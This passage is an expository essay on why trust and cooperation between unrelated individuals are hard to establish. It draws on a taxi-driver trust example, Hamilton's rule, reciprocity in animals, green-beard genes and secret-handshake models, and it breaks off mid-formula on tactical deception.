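# Detecting Cooperative Intent When Deception Pays: Why Trust Between Non-Kin Is Hard to Establish

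## What it means to trust a stranger

Strangers, like relatives, can often gain by helping one another. When two non-kin (individuals with no close common ancestry) have a chance to cooperate, each must judge whether the other intends to do their part. This is hard because a cheat profits from looking like an honest partner. Cooperators prosper if they can deal mainly with other cooperators, a pattern called assortment. In *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010) suggest that cooperation between non-kin is rare in nature because intentions are so hard to detect.

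### The driver's decision

A taxi driver in a dangerous city at night sees a stranger hail her from the kerb. He may be a passenger or a robber posing as one, and she has a few seconds to decide whether to stop. The values below are invented, but they put the outcomes in a plausible order.

| What happens | Driver | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| She drives on | 0 | 0 |
| She stops; he is honest and behaves | 3 | 2 |
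| She stops; he is honest but robs her | −3 | −4 |
| She stops; he is a robber but behaves | 3 | 1 |
| She stops; he is a robber and robs her | −3 | 4 |

The honest man prefers paying for his ride, which has a payoff of 2 for him, to robbing the driver, which has a payoff of −4. The −4 represents the guilt, fear or trouble a robbery would bring him. He need not be virtuous, since a man too busy or too timid to rob her is as safe a passenger as a man of principle. The robber gets 4 from robbing her and only 1 from paying, so he would rather rob. If the driver knew which type of man was waiting at the kerb, she would know whether to pick him up.

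She does not know, so she has to think in chances. Let *p* be the chance that the stranger is honest. Stopping brings her 3 with chance *p* and costs her 3 with chance 1 − *p*, which averages 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3. That is better than the 0 she gets by driving on only if *p* is above one half. More generally, let G be her gain over refusing when the passenger is honest, and L her loss when he is not. Stopping pays when *p*G is larger than (1 − *p*)L, which rearranges to:

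*p* > L / (G + L)

The threshold rises quickly as the possible loss grows. If the danger is murder and she puts the loss at 297 instead of 3, she should stop only if the chance that the stranger is honest is above 297/300, or 99 percent.

The driver loses out by not knowing whom to trust, even on nights when nobody robs her. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people who hail her are honest and she cannot tell which. Carrying everyone would earn her 120 from the honest ones and lose her 180 to the others, so she carries no one. The 40 honest people walk home, each 2 worse off, and she forgoes the 120 she would have gained from carrying them. If 90 in 100 were honest, she would stop for everyone and gain 240, compared with 270 if she knew whom to trust, so telling people apart would matter much less.

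### Two games

In game theory, a cooperator gives something up to benefit a partner, and a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up. The best-known model of the temptation to defect is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two strangers can each do the other a favour, and the giver loses 1 while the recipient gains 3. Each ends with 2 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver ends with −1 and the other with 3. Each is better off by 1 if they withhold the favour, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both withhold it and end with 0 instead of 2.

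The driver's situation is closer to a trust game, in which one player chooses whether to rely on another, who may then honour or exploit that reliance. *The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner, 2017) describes a laboratory version in which an investor holds £100 and may send any of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, say by four, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the £400, both do well. But a trustee who cares only about money will keep all of it, and an investor who foresees this will keep the £100.

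In a trust game only the first mover can be exploited, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players can. The second mover can still lose out. A driver who recognises a robber refuses him, and the robber gets 0. The robber would have preferred a peaceful ride, worth 1, but once in the cab he would want to rob the driver, which is worth 4 to him.

### What the driver is trying to detect

The driver cares about the stranger's intention, meaning what he aims to do in her cab tonight. This can differ from his disposition, or standing tendency, since a habitual thief may only want to get home and desperation may drive someone to steal for the first time. Trust also involves competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people means relying on them to be both able and willing to do something, and being vulnerable to betrayal by them. A passenger who means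 to pay but whose card does not work is willing but unable. Game theorists use the word "type" for the hidden motives that determine whether a partner will cooperate or cheat.

Trust becomes an issue only when a stranger could be one of several types. If the driver knew that everyone who hailed her would gain by behaving and lose by robbing her, she could stop for all of them without needing to trust them. The political theorist Russell Hardin nevertheless based his account of trust on self-interest. In his account, a trustworthy person takes the other's interests into his own because he wants the relationship to continue. The truster can still have doubts, since she may not know how much he wants that. The account suits a regular customer better than a stranger, and Faulkner objects that it gives no reason to expect good behaviour in a single encounter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy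 adds a case in which the interest is real but the trust is misplaced. An employer treats the women who work for him well only because he wants them nearby to fantasise about. They can rely on him, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Reliability could still be enough for a driver who wants to get through the night.

Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger cannot see his motives, so she has to judge by what she can observe. Some of this consists of cues, which are features that carry information although nobody displays them for that purpose. A limp, for example, is a cue that a man would find it hard to run off without paying. A signal is a feature or act that someone displays to change what another person believes or does, as when a man steps under a street lamp and shows his empty hands. A cue can become a signal once its bearer notices how others interpret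 it, so a robber can fake a limp to seem unable to run.

The driver may also misjudge a stranger without being deceived. If she takes his trembling hands for nerves before a crime when he is merely ill, she has made an error, whereas deception requires someone who intends her to get it wrong. Similarly, a passenger who forgets to pay costs her as much as one who runs, but she learns much less from the forgetful one about what he will do next time. Barrett and colleagues make this point about cheating in general. If the aim is to sort partners by their motives, a deliberate breach is worth noticing in a way that an accident is not.

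This gives the driver two problems. The primary problem of trust is to tell which type she is facing. She looks for evidence, which raises the secondary problem of telling whether the stranger has faked it. A kind uncle smiles because he is kind, but if people treat smiling as proof of kindness, a wicked uncle has a reason to smile too. The secondary problem remains even among old acquaintances. A banker who lends to a long-standing client over the telephone may have no doubts about the client, but still needs to know that the voice on the line is his.

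### When reliance looks irrational

Faulkner describes the philosophical problem as three conditions that often hold together. First, a person needs to rely on someone else, and the worst outcome is to rely on him and be let down. Second, the two will deal with each other only once, or a fixed number of times. (With a fixed number, the other person has no reason to be reliable in the last meeting, so he has none in the one before it, and so on back to the first.) Third, the person knows nothing about the other's motives, but knows that people in general have some motive to be unreliable. Under these conditions reliance seems irrational, yet people rely on strangers all the time.

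The third condition prevents the driver from using the acceptance rule. She can calculate that the chance of honesty must be above one half, but she has no figure for the actual chance. In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) insist that trust involves uncertainty rather than risk, because a truster, unlike a gambler, usually does not know the odds. They add that outside the laboratory, the trusted party often has an incentive to hide what he stands to gain.

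One solution, which Faulkner calls external, is to change the situation, for instance by adding penalties or future dealings. An internal solution would show that reliance is rational even with all three conditions in place, and he examines several attempts at one. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people benefit from being disposed to cooperate on fair terms with others who share that disposition, because known opportunists are shut out of dealings. Faulkner replies that this works only if fair-minded people can recognise one another, or are common enough that their mistakes do not ruin them. To rely on either, a person would need knowledge about motives, which the third condition rules out. Philip Pettit argued instead that trusting a man shows that one thinks well of him, and that his desire for good opinion gives him a reason to keep it. Faulkner accepts that the man has this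 desire but not that it will outweigh his other motives, since a robber might enjoy the driver's good opinion and still prefer to take her money.

Faulkner's own answer follows Bernard Williams, who held that no society can function if its members value truthfulness only for what it brings them. On this view, people must value trustworthiness for its own sake, so that another person's dependence on them is itself a reason not to let that person down. This plausibly explains why some passengers are honest, but it does not help the driver identify them. I think her problem remains about as unsolved as it was on Gauthier's and Pettit's accounts.

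### What people do with five dollars

Experiments give some idea of whether people follow the acceptance rule when the stakes are small. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews studies in which a participant could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner. If the participant gave it away, it became $20, and the partner could return $10 or keep everything. The participant could gain or lose $5, so the break-even chance was one half, as it is for the driver. In two early studies, participants put the chance that the partner would return money at 45 and 59 percent on average. They said they would want, on average, a 62 and 75 percent chance of winning before staking $5 on a lottery to win $10. Judged by their own answers, only 30 percent should have trusted the partner, but 64 percent did in the first study and 56 percent in the second.

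The gap depends partly on the standard used to judge the decision. The average participant in the second study expected better than even odds, which is enough for someone who minds losing $5 no more than she enjoys gaining it. Still, many people trusted a person at odds they said they would refuse in a lottery. They also underestimated their partners, 79 and 90 percent of whom returned the money. At those rates, handing over $5 brought back $7.90 or $9 on average.

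Dunning and colleagues explain the extra trust by a social norm: people feel that to withhold the money would insult the partner's character. In one experiment they had some partners decide by flipping a coin, so that character no longer came into it. The rate of trust fell from 67 to 44 percent, although the coin slightly improved the odds of getting money back. In another comparison 63 and 56 percent of students trusted in a trust game, while only 31 and 36 percent cooperated when the same payoffs came in the form of a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous choices. (It was not a true prisoner's dilemma, as Dunning and colleagues acknowledge, because a participant facing a cooperative partner earned more by cooperating than by playing safe.)

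Krueger and colleagues doubt that there can be a general norm of trusting. They argue that anyone who always followed it would be easy to exploit, and that people would punish those who broke it, which does not seem to happen. But a norm can also work through guilt. In the experiments that Dunning and colleagues report, the tension and guilt people expected to feel if they withheld trust predicted their choices somewhat better than their expectations of repayment did. These findings pose a difficulty for Faulkner's view that trust includes a presumption that the other person is trustworthy, since many participants handed over money without presuming this. Pettit's account fits the evidence a little better, because privacy did not change how often people trusted but made their partners less likely to honour that trust.

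It is unclear how far these findings apply to a driver deciding whether to stop for a stranger. When participants were asked why they had trusted, they most often said that it was only $5. A driver has far more to lose, and drivers in dangerous cities look strangers over before they stop.

Relatives share genes by descent, so a gene for helping can spread through the copies carried by the relatives who receive the help. Helping a stranger brings no such genetic return, so it benefits the helper only if the stranger or someone else gives something back.

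## Why relatives find each other more easily than willing cooperators do

When unrelated individuals trade favours, biologists call the exchange reciprocity, or reciprocal altruism. In theory it should survive about as well as help between relatives, yet many biologists think it is much less common. Barrett and colleagues explain the gap with an argument in four steps:

- Reciprocity is about as stable as altruism towards kin, provided that cooperators can assort.
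- Reciprocity is nevertheless far rarer in nature.
- To assort, individuals must detect something they cannot see. Among relatives this is shared genes, and among non-kin it is a shared intention to cooperate.
- Common ancestry leaves reliable cues, whereas a partner can hide his intentions or fake them.

They also suggest that human mindreading, the ability to infer what others believe and intend, evolved together with human cooperation. If the same mathematics governs both kinds of help but only one is common, the difference should lie in the information available. This argument by elimination holds only if nothing else important differs between them.

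### How much sorting cooperation needs

Take the favour from the prisoner's dilemma above, which costs the giver 1 and brings the recipient 3. Call the cost *c* and the benefit *b*. Suppose cooperators always help whoever they meet and defectors never do. A cooperator receives help with chance *h*<sub>C</sub>, so she averages *bh*<sub>C</sub> − *c*. A defector receives help with chance *h*<sub>D</sub> and averages *bh*<sub>D</sub>. Cooperators do better, and leave more offspring, when:

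*b*(*h*<sub>C</sub> − *h*<sub>D</sub>) > *c*

For helping to spread when its benefit is 3 and its cost is 1, a cooperator's chance of receiving help must exceed a defector's by more than one third. If everyone meets at random, the two chances are equal and helping dies out, however large the benefit. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) derive an equivalent condition in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* for groups whose members share equally in what the cooperators contribute. Any benefit larger than the cost is enough if cooperators meet only cooperators, but cooperation always loses if every group contains exactly one cooperator.

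The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Under this rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene from a common ancestor. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

Suppose that individuals interact only with one kind of relative and that a fraction *x* of the population carries the helping gene. A helper's relative shares the gene by descent with chance *r*, and otherwise carries it with the same chance *x* as anyone else, so the helper receives help with chance *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*. A non-helper's relative shares the non-helping version by descent with chance *r*, so the non-helper receives help with chance (1 − *r*)*x*. A helper's chance of receiving help is therefore higher by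 *r*. If helping gives the recipient 3 units of benefit and takes 1 from the helper, helpers do better than non-helpers among full siblings, where *r* is 1/2 and the expected extra benefit is 1.5, but not among half-siblings, where *r* is 1/4 and the expected extra benefit is 0.75.

Hamilton came to see kinship as only one way of producing the required association, as he wrote in a 1975 paper quoted in *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011). The 2011 paper adds that his approach covers populations where individuals seldom move far, so that their neighbours tend to be kin. In such a population, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives, without having to recognise them. However, neighbours also compete for food and space, which can cancel some of the advantage.

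Reciprocity can also satisfy the condition. *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism* (Fletcher and Zwick, 2006) pairs unrelated players at random for ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a basic income of 1 per round. Some players always defect. Others play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 40 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14. With these payoffs, tit for tat earns more on average than always defecting once more than one player in 27 uses it.

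This supports the claim that reciprocity can be as stable as kin altruism, but it also shows how a player can cooperate without reading intentions. A tit-for-tat player loses 1 to a defector in the first round and then copies the defector's previous move. The driver cannot do this, because she has to decide before the stranger has done anything, and one robbery may harm her far more than one unreturned favour.

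### How good a judge must be

Barrett and colleagues do not quantify how reliably cooperators must detect one another, but a simple model, invented here for illustration, gives a rough idea. Individuals meet only once, in random pairs. A cooperator helps anyone she judges to be a cooperator, and a defector never helps. She judges correctly with probability *a*, whichever type she meets, and judging does not reduce her payoff.

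In a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, each gives help in a fraction *a* of her meetings and receives it equally often, so she averages *a*(*b* − *c*). A rare defector receives help only when someone misjudges him, which gives him (1 − *a*)*b*. The cooperators keep him from spreading if *a*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *a*)*b*, which rearranges to:

*a* > *b* / (2*b* − *c*)

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the accuracy threshold is 60 percent. Judges who are right 70 percent of the time average 1.4, while a defector among them averages 0.9. If they judge by tossing a coin, they average 1 and the defector averages 1.5. The threshold rises to 75 percent if the cost is 2, and it never falls below 50 percent, however small the cost. This is still the assortment condition, except that cooperators now bear the cost only when they help. Fletcher and Zwick's general version also compares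 the help that carriers of a gene receive with the help they give.

Sixty percent is not much better than guessing, so established cooperators could survive with quite poor judgement. Getting started is harder. A lone cooperator among defectors has nobody to gain from, and she loses *c* each time she mistakes a defector for a friend. The defectors around her neither gain nor lose. Unless her judgement is perfect she does worse than they do, and her type cannot spread. If a fraction *x* of the population are cooperators, they do better than defectors only when:

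*x* > (1 − *a*)*c* / [(*b* − *c*)(2*a* − 1)]

| Accuracy of judgement | Share of cooperators needed before they spread (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) |
|---|---|
| 60% | They never spread |
| 70% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 2.8% |

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, reach a similar result with a model in which cooperators always recognise one another but help defectors in a proportion *s* of encounters. Defectors cannot invade if *b* − *c* > *sb*, and cooperators cannot invade a population of defectors. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators resist invasion even if they are fooled in almost two thirds of their meetings with defectors, because they never refuse one another. In the 60 percent model, they refuse other cooperators as often as they help defectors, so they also lose the benefits of those partnerships.

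Kinship could give cooperation its start. A rare cooperator who judges others with 80 percent accuracy breaks even if one in nine of those she meets is also a cooperator. The chance that a first cousin is also a cooperator is at least one in eight. Loosely related neighbours might therefore sustain help that later extends to non-kin. Cooperation among kin and among non-kin would then be less separate than is assumed in the argument from their different frequencies.

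The accuracy the driver needs to break even depends on how many of the people who hail her are honest. If 40 of every 100 are honest and she stops only for those she judges honest, she also breaks even at 60 percent accuracy, though the match is a coincidence. She would earn 72 from 24 honest passengers and lose 72 to 24 robbers. At 80 percent accuracy she would make 60, half of what she would make if she judged everyone correctly.

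Both calculations treat accuracy as fixed, but it will fall if defectors get better at looking honest. They also assume that judges err equally often about both types, but a cautious judge would turn away more honest partners to admit fewer cheats.

### How people recognise a sibling

Kinship is as invisible as intention, but it is tied to events that others can observe. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for the cues that people use to recognise siblings. They asked more than 600 people about their family history, how much they helped a particular sibling, and how they felt about incest. Incest is relevant because a mechanism for recognising siblings should discourage people from mating with them as well as encourage people to help them.

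The stronger cue was seeing one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn. Only the older sibling can see this, since the younger was not yet born when the older was a baby. The other cue is how long the two children lived together while their parents looked after them. People who had seen their mother care for the newborn gave the sibling a lot of help and felt a strong aversion to incest, regardless of how long they had lived together. Among people who had not seen this, both help and aversion increased with the time they had lived together.

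In 128 sibling pairs in which the subject was the elder, Lieberman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between altruism towards the younger sibling and having seen their mother care for that sibling as a newborn. Controlling for time spent living together reduced this to 0.22. Time together correlated with altruism at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after controlling for the newborn cue. These correlations are modest, and the researchers could not ethically assign children to families to test the cause. But the cues predicted behaviour better than subjects' beliefs about relatedness did. Years of living together predicted how much subjects helped a sibling even when they believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling.

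To pass as a brother by these cues, a cheat would have to arrive in infancy and stay for years. The evidence also stays valid. If the man at the kerb is the driver's brother, she has known that since childhood, and no later change in his motives can make it false, though she may still wonder whether he will pay. Evidence that a stranger is honest can go out of date, because he can become dishonest from one day to the next.

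Judging intentions is easier than recognizing kin in one respect, because people can learn the cues from experience. Lieberman and colleagues argue that evolution must have built in the cues to kinship, because nobody could learn which cues indicate relatedness without already knowing who is related. A driver who survives a robbery knows who the robber was and can learn what to look for next time, at least until robbers also learn what drivers look for.

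### When the cues to kinship fail

Kin cues sometimes fail. In blended families, according to *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, living together influences relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness does. People can also fail to recognise real kin. *Family ties*, a study of help between households, finds that people give less aid to relatives connected to them through infidelity. Children born of infidelity usually live apart from their fathers, so paternal relatives have little chance to recognise them as kin. But a wronged wife also has reason to discourage her family from helping her husband's other children, so the reduced aid may not reflect a failure of recognition.

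Brood parasites show that deception can exploit kin cues too. A cuckoo lays her egg in another species' nest, and the hosts raise the chick as their own. Many hosts reject eggs that look wrong, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that closely resemble those of their hosts. So kin cues are more reliable than signs of intention, but they can still be faked. Where a parasite can benefit from posing as offspring, kin recognition faces the same kind of arms race that Barrett and colleagues describe for intentions.

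The best argument that relatives find each other more easily is that reproduction keeps producing relatives. However many cuckoos there are, each successful brood gives its parents real offspring, and across birds as a whole the young in a nest usually belong to the pair feeding them. A simple rule such as "feed whatever begs in my nest" therefore stays useful in most species. Nothing similar guarantees a supply of honest partners. If defectors outbreed cooperators, the next generation contains fewer cooperators, and a cue that once identified a good partner most of the time may lead an animal to choose a cheat.

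### Rival explanations for the rarity of reciprocity

Barrett and colleagues cite Hammerstein's *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003) for the premise that reciprocity is rare. But Hammerstein gives several reasons for the rarity, and only some concern intentions. One is that real animals, unlike partners in the standard models, don't have to stay together, so one can take a benefit and leave before the other can retaliate.

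Hammerstein illustrates this with the black hamlet, a fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Two mates take turns releasing a parcel of eggs for the other to fertilise. Eggs are scarcer than sperm, so a fish might gain by fertilising a parcel and then deserting. But it would have to find a new mate before the spawning period ends that evening, while its present mate still has eggs to offer. In Hammerstein's view, the drawbacks of switching keep the pair together more than any threat of retaliation does. Cooperation is harder to maintain in other settings, where partners are easy to replace.

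Barrett and colleagues could answer that deserting benefits an animal only because its next partner doesn't recognise it as a deserter. If others could see that an animal intended to take and run, none would deal with it, wherever it went. Hammerstein reports a suggestion that gossip and suspicion of strangers can offset the effect of mobility. Gossip supplies information about a partner and suspicion substitutes for missing information, so the two explanations are closer on this point than they first appear.

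Delay is a more independent obstacle. Hammerstein describes an experiment in which captive blue jays played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. Defection paid immediately and cooperation paid slightly later, and the birds failed to learn lasting cooperation. In a later version, food from either choice collected in a transparent box that opened only afterwards, which removed the difference in timing. Now they learned to cooperate. The jays' partners had not become any easier to read, so the difficulty in the first experiment must have been something else. Hammerstein adds that the convincing cases of reciprocity in animals mostly involve quick exchanges. Impala, for example, take turns to remove ticks from each other's heads and necks, which they cannot groom for themselves. (Blood-sharing in vampire bats looks like an exception, but its interpretation is disputed.)

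Stevens and Hauser (2004) generalise this and predict that reciprocity will be rare because it requires more mental ability than most animals have. The abilities they list include estimating time, waiting for rewards, remembering reputations and detecting cheats. Detecting cheats overlaps with Barrett and colleagues' explanation, but an animal could judge intentions very well and still be too impatient to reciprocate.

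One reply is that natural selection can produce specialised abilities where they are useful. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, points to birds that remember thousands of places where they have hidden food, and criticises the jay experiments for leaving out the natural social cues that might trigger cooperation. This seems a fair objection to treating general learning ability as a fixed limit. It is also a problem for Barrett and colleagues, since selection might be expected to produce good judges of intention too. They have to answer that judging intention is a different task, because cheats are under pressure to defeat whatever method their partners use to detect them, while hidden seeds do not evolve to defeat a bird's memory.

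Hammerstein's remaining point about judgement supports them more directly. An animal that receives no help must work out whether its partner refused, tried and failed, or was doing something else entirely. Hammerstein calls this the attribution problem and thinks that solving it takes advanced cognitive abilities. But this doesn't show that attribution is the main obstacle among several. To show that, researchers would need to compare species or situations where intentions are easier or harder to read, but where delay, mobility and how much helpers give up are much the same. The blue jay experiments did roughly the reverse, varying other conditions while intentions stayed about as easy to read.

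### Whether reciprocity is rare at all

Reviews such as Tim Clutton-Brock's in 2009 conclude that reciprocity is absent or very rare outside humans, but Carter thinks it seems rare largely because researchers have narrowed the definition. Robert Trivers used the term reciprocal altruism broadly when he introduced it in 1971. After Robert Axelrod and Hamilton modelled reciprocity with tit for tat in 1981, many researchers began to look for that specific strategy. Some required evidence that animals understood the payoffs and kept score. Others looked only for quick responses between two partners, and ignored the partners' earlier history and their option of choosing someone else.

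Carter instead counts as reciprocity any case in which an individual adjusts its help according to what it gets back. By that standard, reciprocity occurs in fungi, plants, fish, birds, rats and primates. Cleaner fish eat dead skin from larger fish, their clients, but can cheat by biting off mucus or living tissue. Clients leave or punish cleaners that cheat them, and avoid cleaners they have seen cheating others. Plants supply resources to bacteria in exchange for nutrients, and can cut off and kill bacteria that give little in return. Some plants adjust the penalty to the size of the shortfall.

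The more recent *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* concerns females that nurse one another's calves. Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you, while generalized reciprocity means helping anyone after someone has helped you. An animal that follows the generalized rule does not have to judge its partner, but a cheat could exploit it for that reason.

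If Carter is right, the claim that reciprocity is far rarer than kin altruism must at least be narrowed. Barrett and colleagues could limit it to help between members of the same species that is returned after a delay and leaves the helper worse off in the meantime. They could also point out that plants and client fish respond to what a partner has already delivered, so a bacterium that supplies no nutrients cannot deceive a plant for long. On this narrower view, exchange should be common where results show quickly and rare where an individual must rely on a partner's intentions. Carter's examples fit this view well, but Hammerstein's emphasis on short delays predicts much the same pattern, so the examples cannot show which explanation is right.

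It is also unclear how badly other animals read intentions. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) notes that many can follow others' friendships and hostilities, remember recent dealings, and perhaps recognise motivations and intentions. Reading a rival's intention to grab fruit is presumably easier than spotting a partner's hidden plan to cheat. Until someone measures how well animals detect hidden plans, nobody can say whether most species fall below a threshold like the 60 percent in the model above.

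### Cooperation without judging motives

Sometimes neither partner has a reason to cheat. Two taxi drivers who follow each other through a dangerous district are both safer immediately, and neither gains by dropping out. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, in which each party benefits another simply by doing what suits itself. In pseudoreciprocity, one party makes a sacrifice to help another because the recipient's self-interested behaviour will inevitably benefit the helper. A partner in either arrangement can be entirely selfish, so its intentions hardly matter.

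Such cases show that non-kin can cooperate without mindreading, but they do not contradict the claim that hidden intentions limit cooperation when cheating pays. The harder cases mix the two. Acacia trees feed nectar to ants that defend them, and Carter notes that the ants' aggression also helps them compete with other ant species, so the tree gets part of its protection as a by-product. Yet the trees also produce nectar that other species struggle to digest and that makes their own ants dependent on it. Their overlapping interests evidently leave some room for exploitation.

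Punishment can make a partner's motives matter less, even when he would otherwise cheat. The robber in the driver's cab gains 4 from robbing her and 1 from paying, so an expected penalty above 3 would make him pay. If the police caught half of all robbers, a penalty above 6 would be enough. Someone would still have to identify the culprit and take on the burden of punishing him, but finding out who committed a robbery is often easier than finding out who intends to. A robber who expects to get away unrecognised is not deterred, so the driver would still need to tell him from an honest passenger before she stopped.

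## How cooperation invites imitation and deceit

The driver could easily tell whom to trust if honest people carried a visible mark and robbers did not. In 1964, Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous feature and makes them notice that feature in others and help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the feature, and biologists have called such genes green-beard genes ever since.

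### Why green beards should be rare

Two people with green beards may have no recent ancestor in common, but they share the gene that makes them help. The review *Selfish genetic elements* explains that the thought experiment was meant to show that the spread of a helping gene depends on whether the recipient carries that gene, not on how much of the rest of their genomes the two individuals share. Between two carriers, *r* in Hamilton's rule is effectively 1, so selection favors helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

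*A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) gives two reasons why biologists long thought real green-beard genes unlikely. A single gene would have to produce both the mark, or "beard", and the right sort of help. A mutant, known as a falsebeard, could also keep the beard but stop helping.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 individuals are true greenbeards, 10 are falsebeards and 40 have no beard. They meet at random, and with each favour the giver again loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. A true greenbeard receives help in half of her meetings and gives it in 60 percent of them, so she averages 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. A falsebeard receives the same help but gives none, so he averages 1.5. The beardless get 0. Falsebeards do best, so they multiply until hardly anyone with a beard helps and a beard no longer reliably identifies a helper.

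*Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* repeats the usual conclusion that the mark and the help must come from one gene, or from several genes so close together that reproduction rarely separates them.

### Ants, yeast and slime moulds

Researchers have found several candidate green-beard genes. In the red imported fire ant, workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack that version, so carriers harm outsiders instead of helping each other. Most other known cases are in microbes that stick together. *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors* describes bacteria with a surface protein, TraA, that binds to matching versions of itself on other cells. The cells then fuse their outer membranes and share the contents. TraA serves as the mark, the means of recognition and the trigger for help, which removes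 one reason to doubt that green beards exist.

Wu and Han tested how well a sticky green beard keeps out cheats in fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. They studied a gene called *gsf2*, whose protein makes cells clump together in acidic surroundings, by comparing an engineered strain that produces the protein with a strain that lacks the gene. Producing the protein slowed growth in ordinary conditions, but in acid the sticky strain grew faster and survived better.

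In a half-and-half mix of the strains, sticky cells made up more than 80 percent of the cells in clumps after 36 hours and less than 20 percent of those floating outside. Another mix had one non-sticky cell for every hundred sticky ones, to imitate a few cheats entering a cooperative population. The share of non-sticky cells fell in acid and stayed near 1 percent without it. Some still got into the clumps, however, and the sticky cells reached a lower density than expected if the non-sticky cells were harmless. When the ordinary laboratory strain replaced the engineered one, the clumps took in many non-sticky cells.

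These cheats lacked both the mark and the helping behavior, so they were not falsebeards. A falsebeard yeast cell would have to stick to other cells without contributing to the clump, which is hard because a cell contributes largely by sticking. This probably explains why such genes can last. A beard, a smile or a way of hailing a taxi is not tied in this way to the behavior it is supposed to predict.

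The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a closer match to the falsebeard. Its cells gather into a body in which some become spores and the rest form a stalk and die. The cells recognise each other through two surface proteins, a signal called TgrC1 and a receptor called TgrB1 that responds to it. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, mixed normal cells with mutants that had no working receptor. The mutants produced more of the spores, and the normal cells formed more of the stalk. Mutants whose receptor was always active ended up in the stalk instead. Because the signal and the response depend on separate proteins, a cell can lose the response and still keep the signal.

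Green beards may be more common than known cases suggest. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* points out that they become hard to identify as they approach fixation, when every member of a population has the gene. Carriers then have no non-carriers left to treat differently.

The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotional displays such as blushing help cooperators find each other. According to *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, the biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West replied that Frank's evolutionary model is a green-beard model and fails once mutation or the reshuffling of genes gives defectors the same display.

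### The secret handshake

A mark can help cooperators get started even if it cannot protect them for long. The economist Arthur Robson showed this in 1990, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, with an idea he called the secret handshake. In a population where everyone defects, a few mutants appear who make a gesture that does them no harm and that the others ignore. A mutant cooperates with anyone who makes the gesture and defects against everyone else.

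The handshaking mutants lose nothing to the defectors and gain 2 each time they meet one another. Even when they make up only 1 percent of the population, they average 0.02, while the defectors average 0. They need no minimum share to spread because they recognise each other perfectly. The cooperators in the previous section's model, who judged partners with 80 percent accuracy, had to make up a sixth of the population first.

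Then someone copies the handshake and defects, benefiting from others' cooperation without returning it, as the falsebeard did. Robson concluded that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the handshake brings cooperation only temporarily. It can bring a lasting improvement in a coordination game, where players do best by making the same choice. For example, when drivers all keep to the same side of the road, none of them would gain by only pretending to. Robson thought the handshake might also make cooperation inevitable in the long run when the same partners play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

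After the copyists take over, everyone makes the old gesture and defects. A new group with a different gesture can then enter, restarting the cycle. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle with a gesture that reduces the payoff of whoever makes it. They found that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. The abstract of the published version states only that it cooperates for a positive fraction of the time. With more frequent mutation, their simulations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation. These were more likely when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator added little more. In some cases, though, a larger reward for cheating increased cooperation, which surprised them.

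Suppose honest people in the driver's city start hailing taxis with two raised fingers. If she stops only for people who make this gesture, an honest passenger gains a ride worth 2 and a robber who learns it gains 4, so the robber has twice as much reason to learn it. The gesture would keep him away only if it were much harder for him to make than for an honest passenger.

### When cheats hide what they have done

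Most cooperators who choose their partners judge them by more than a single gesture. They may remember how someone behaved or ask others about him. McNally and Jackson gave these cooperators two kinds of opponent. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers also never help, but they hide it, for example by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about their past.

The honest defector is the case from the previous section: conditional cooperators mistakenly help him in a proportion *s* of encounters. The deceiver has a further chance *q* of escaping detection. If he fails, the cooperator may still help him by the ordinary mistake, so the total proportion of encounters in which he gets help is:

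*f* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

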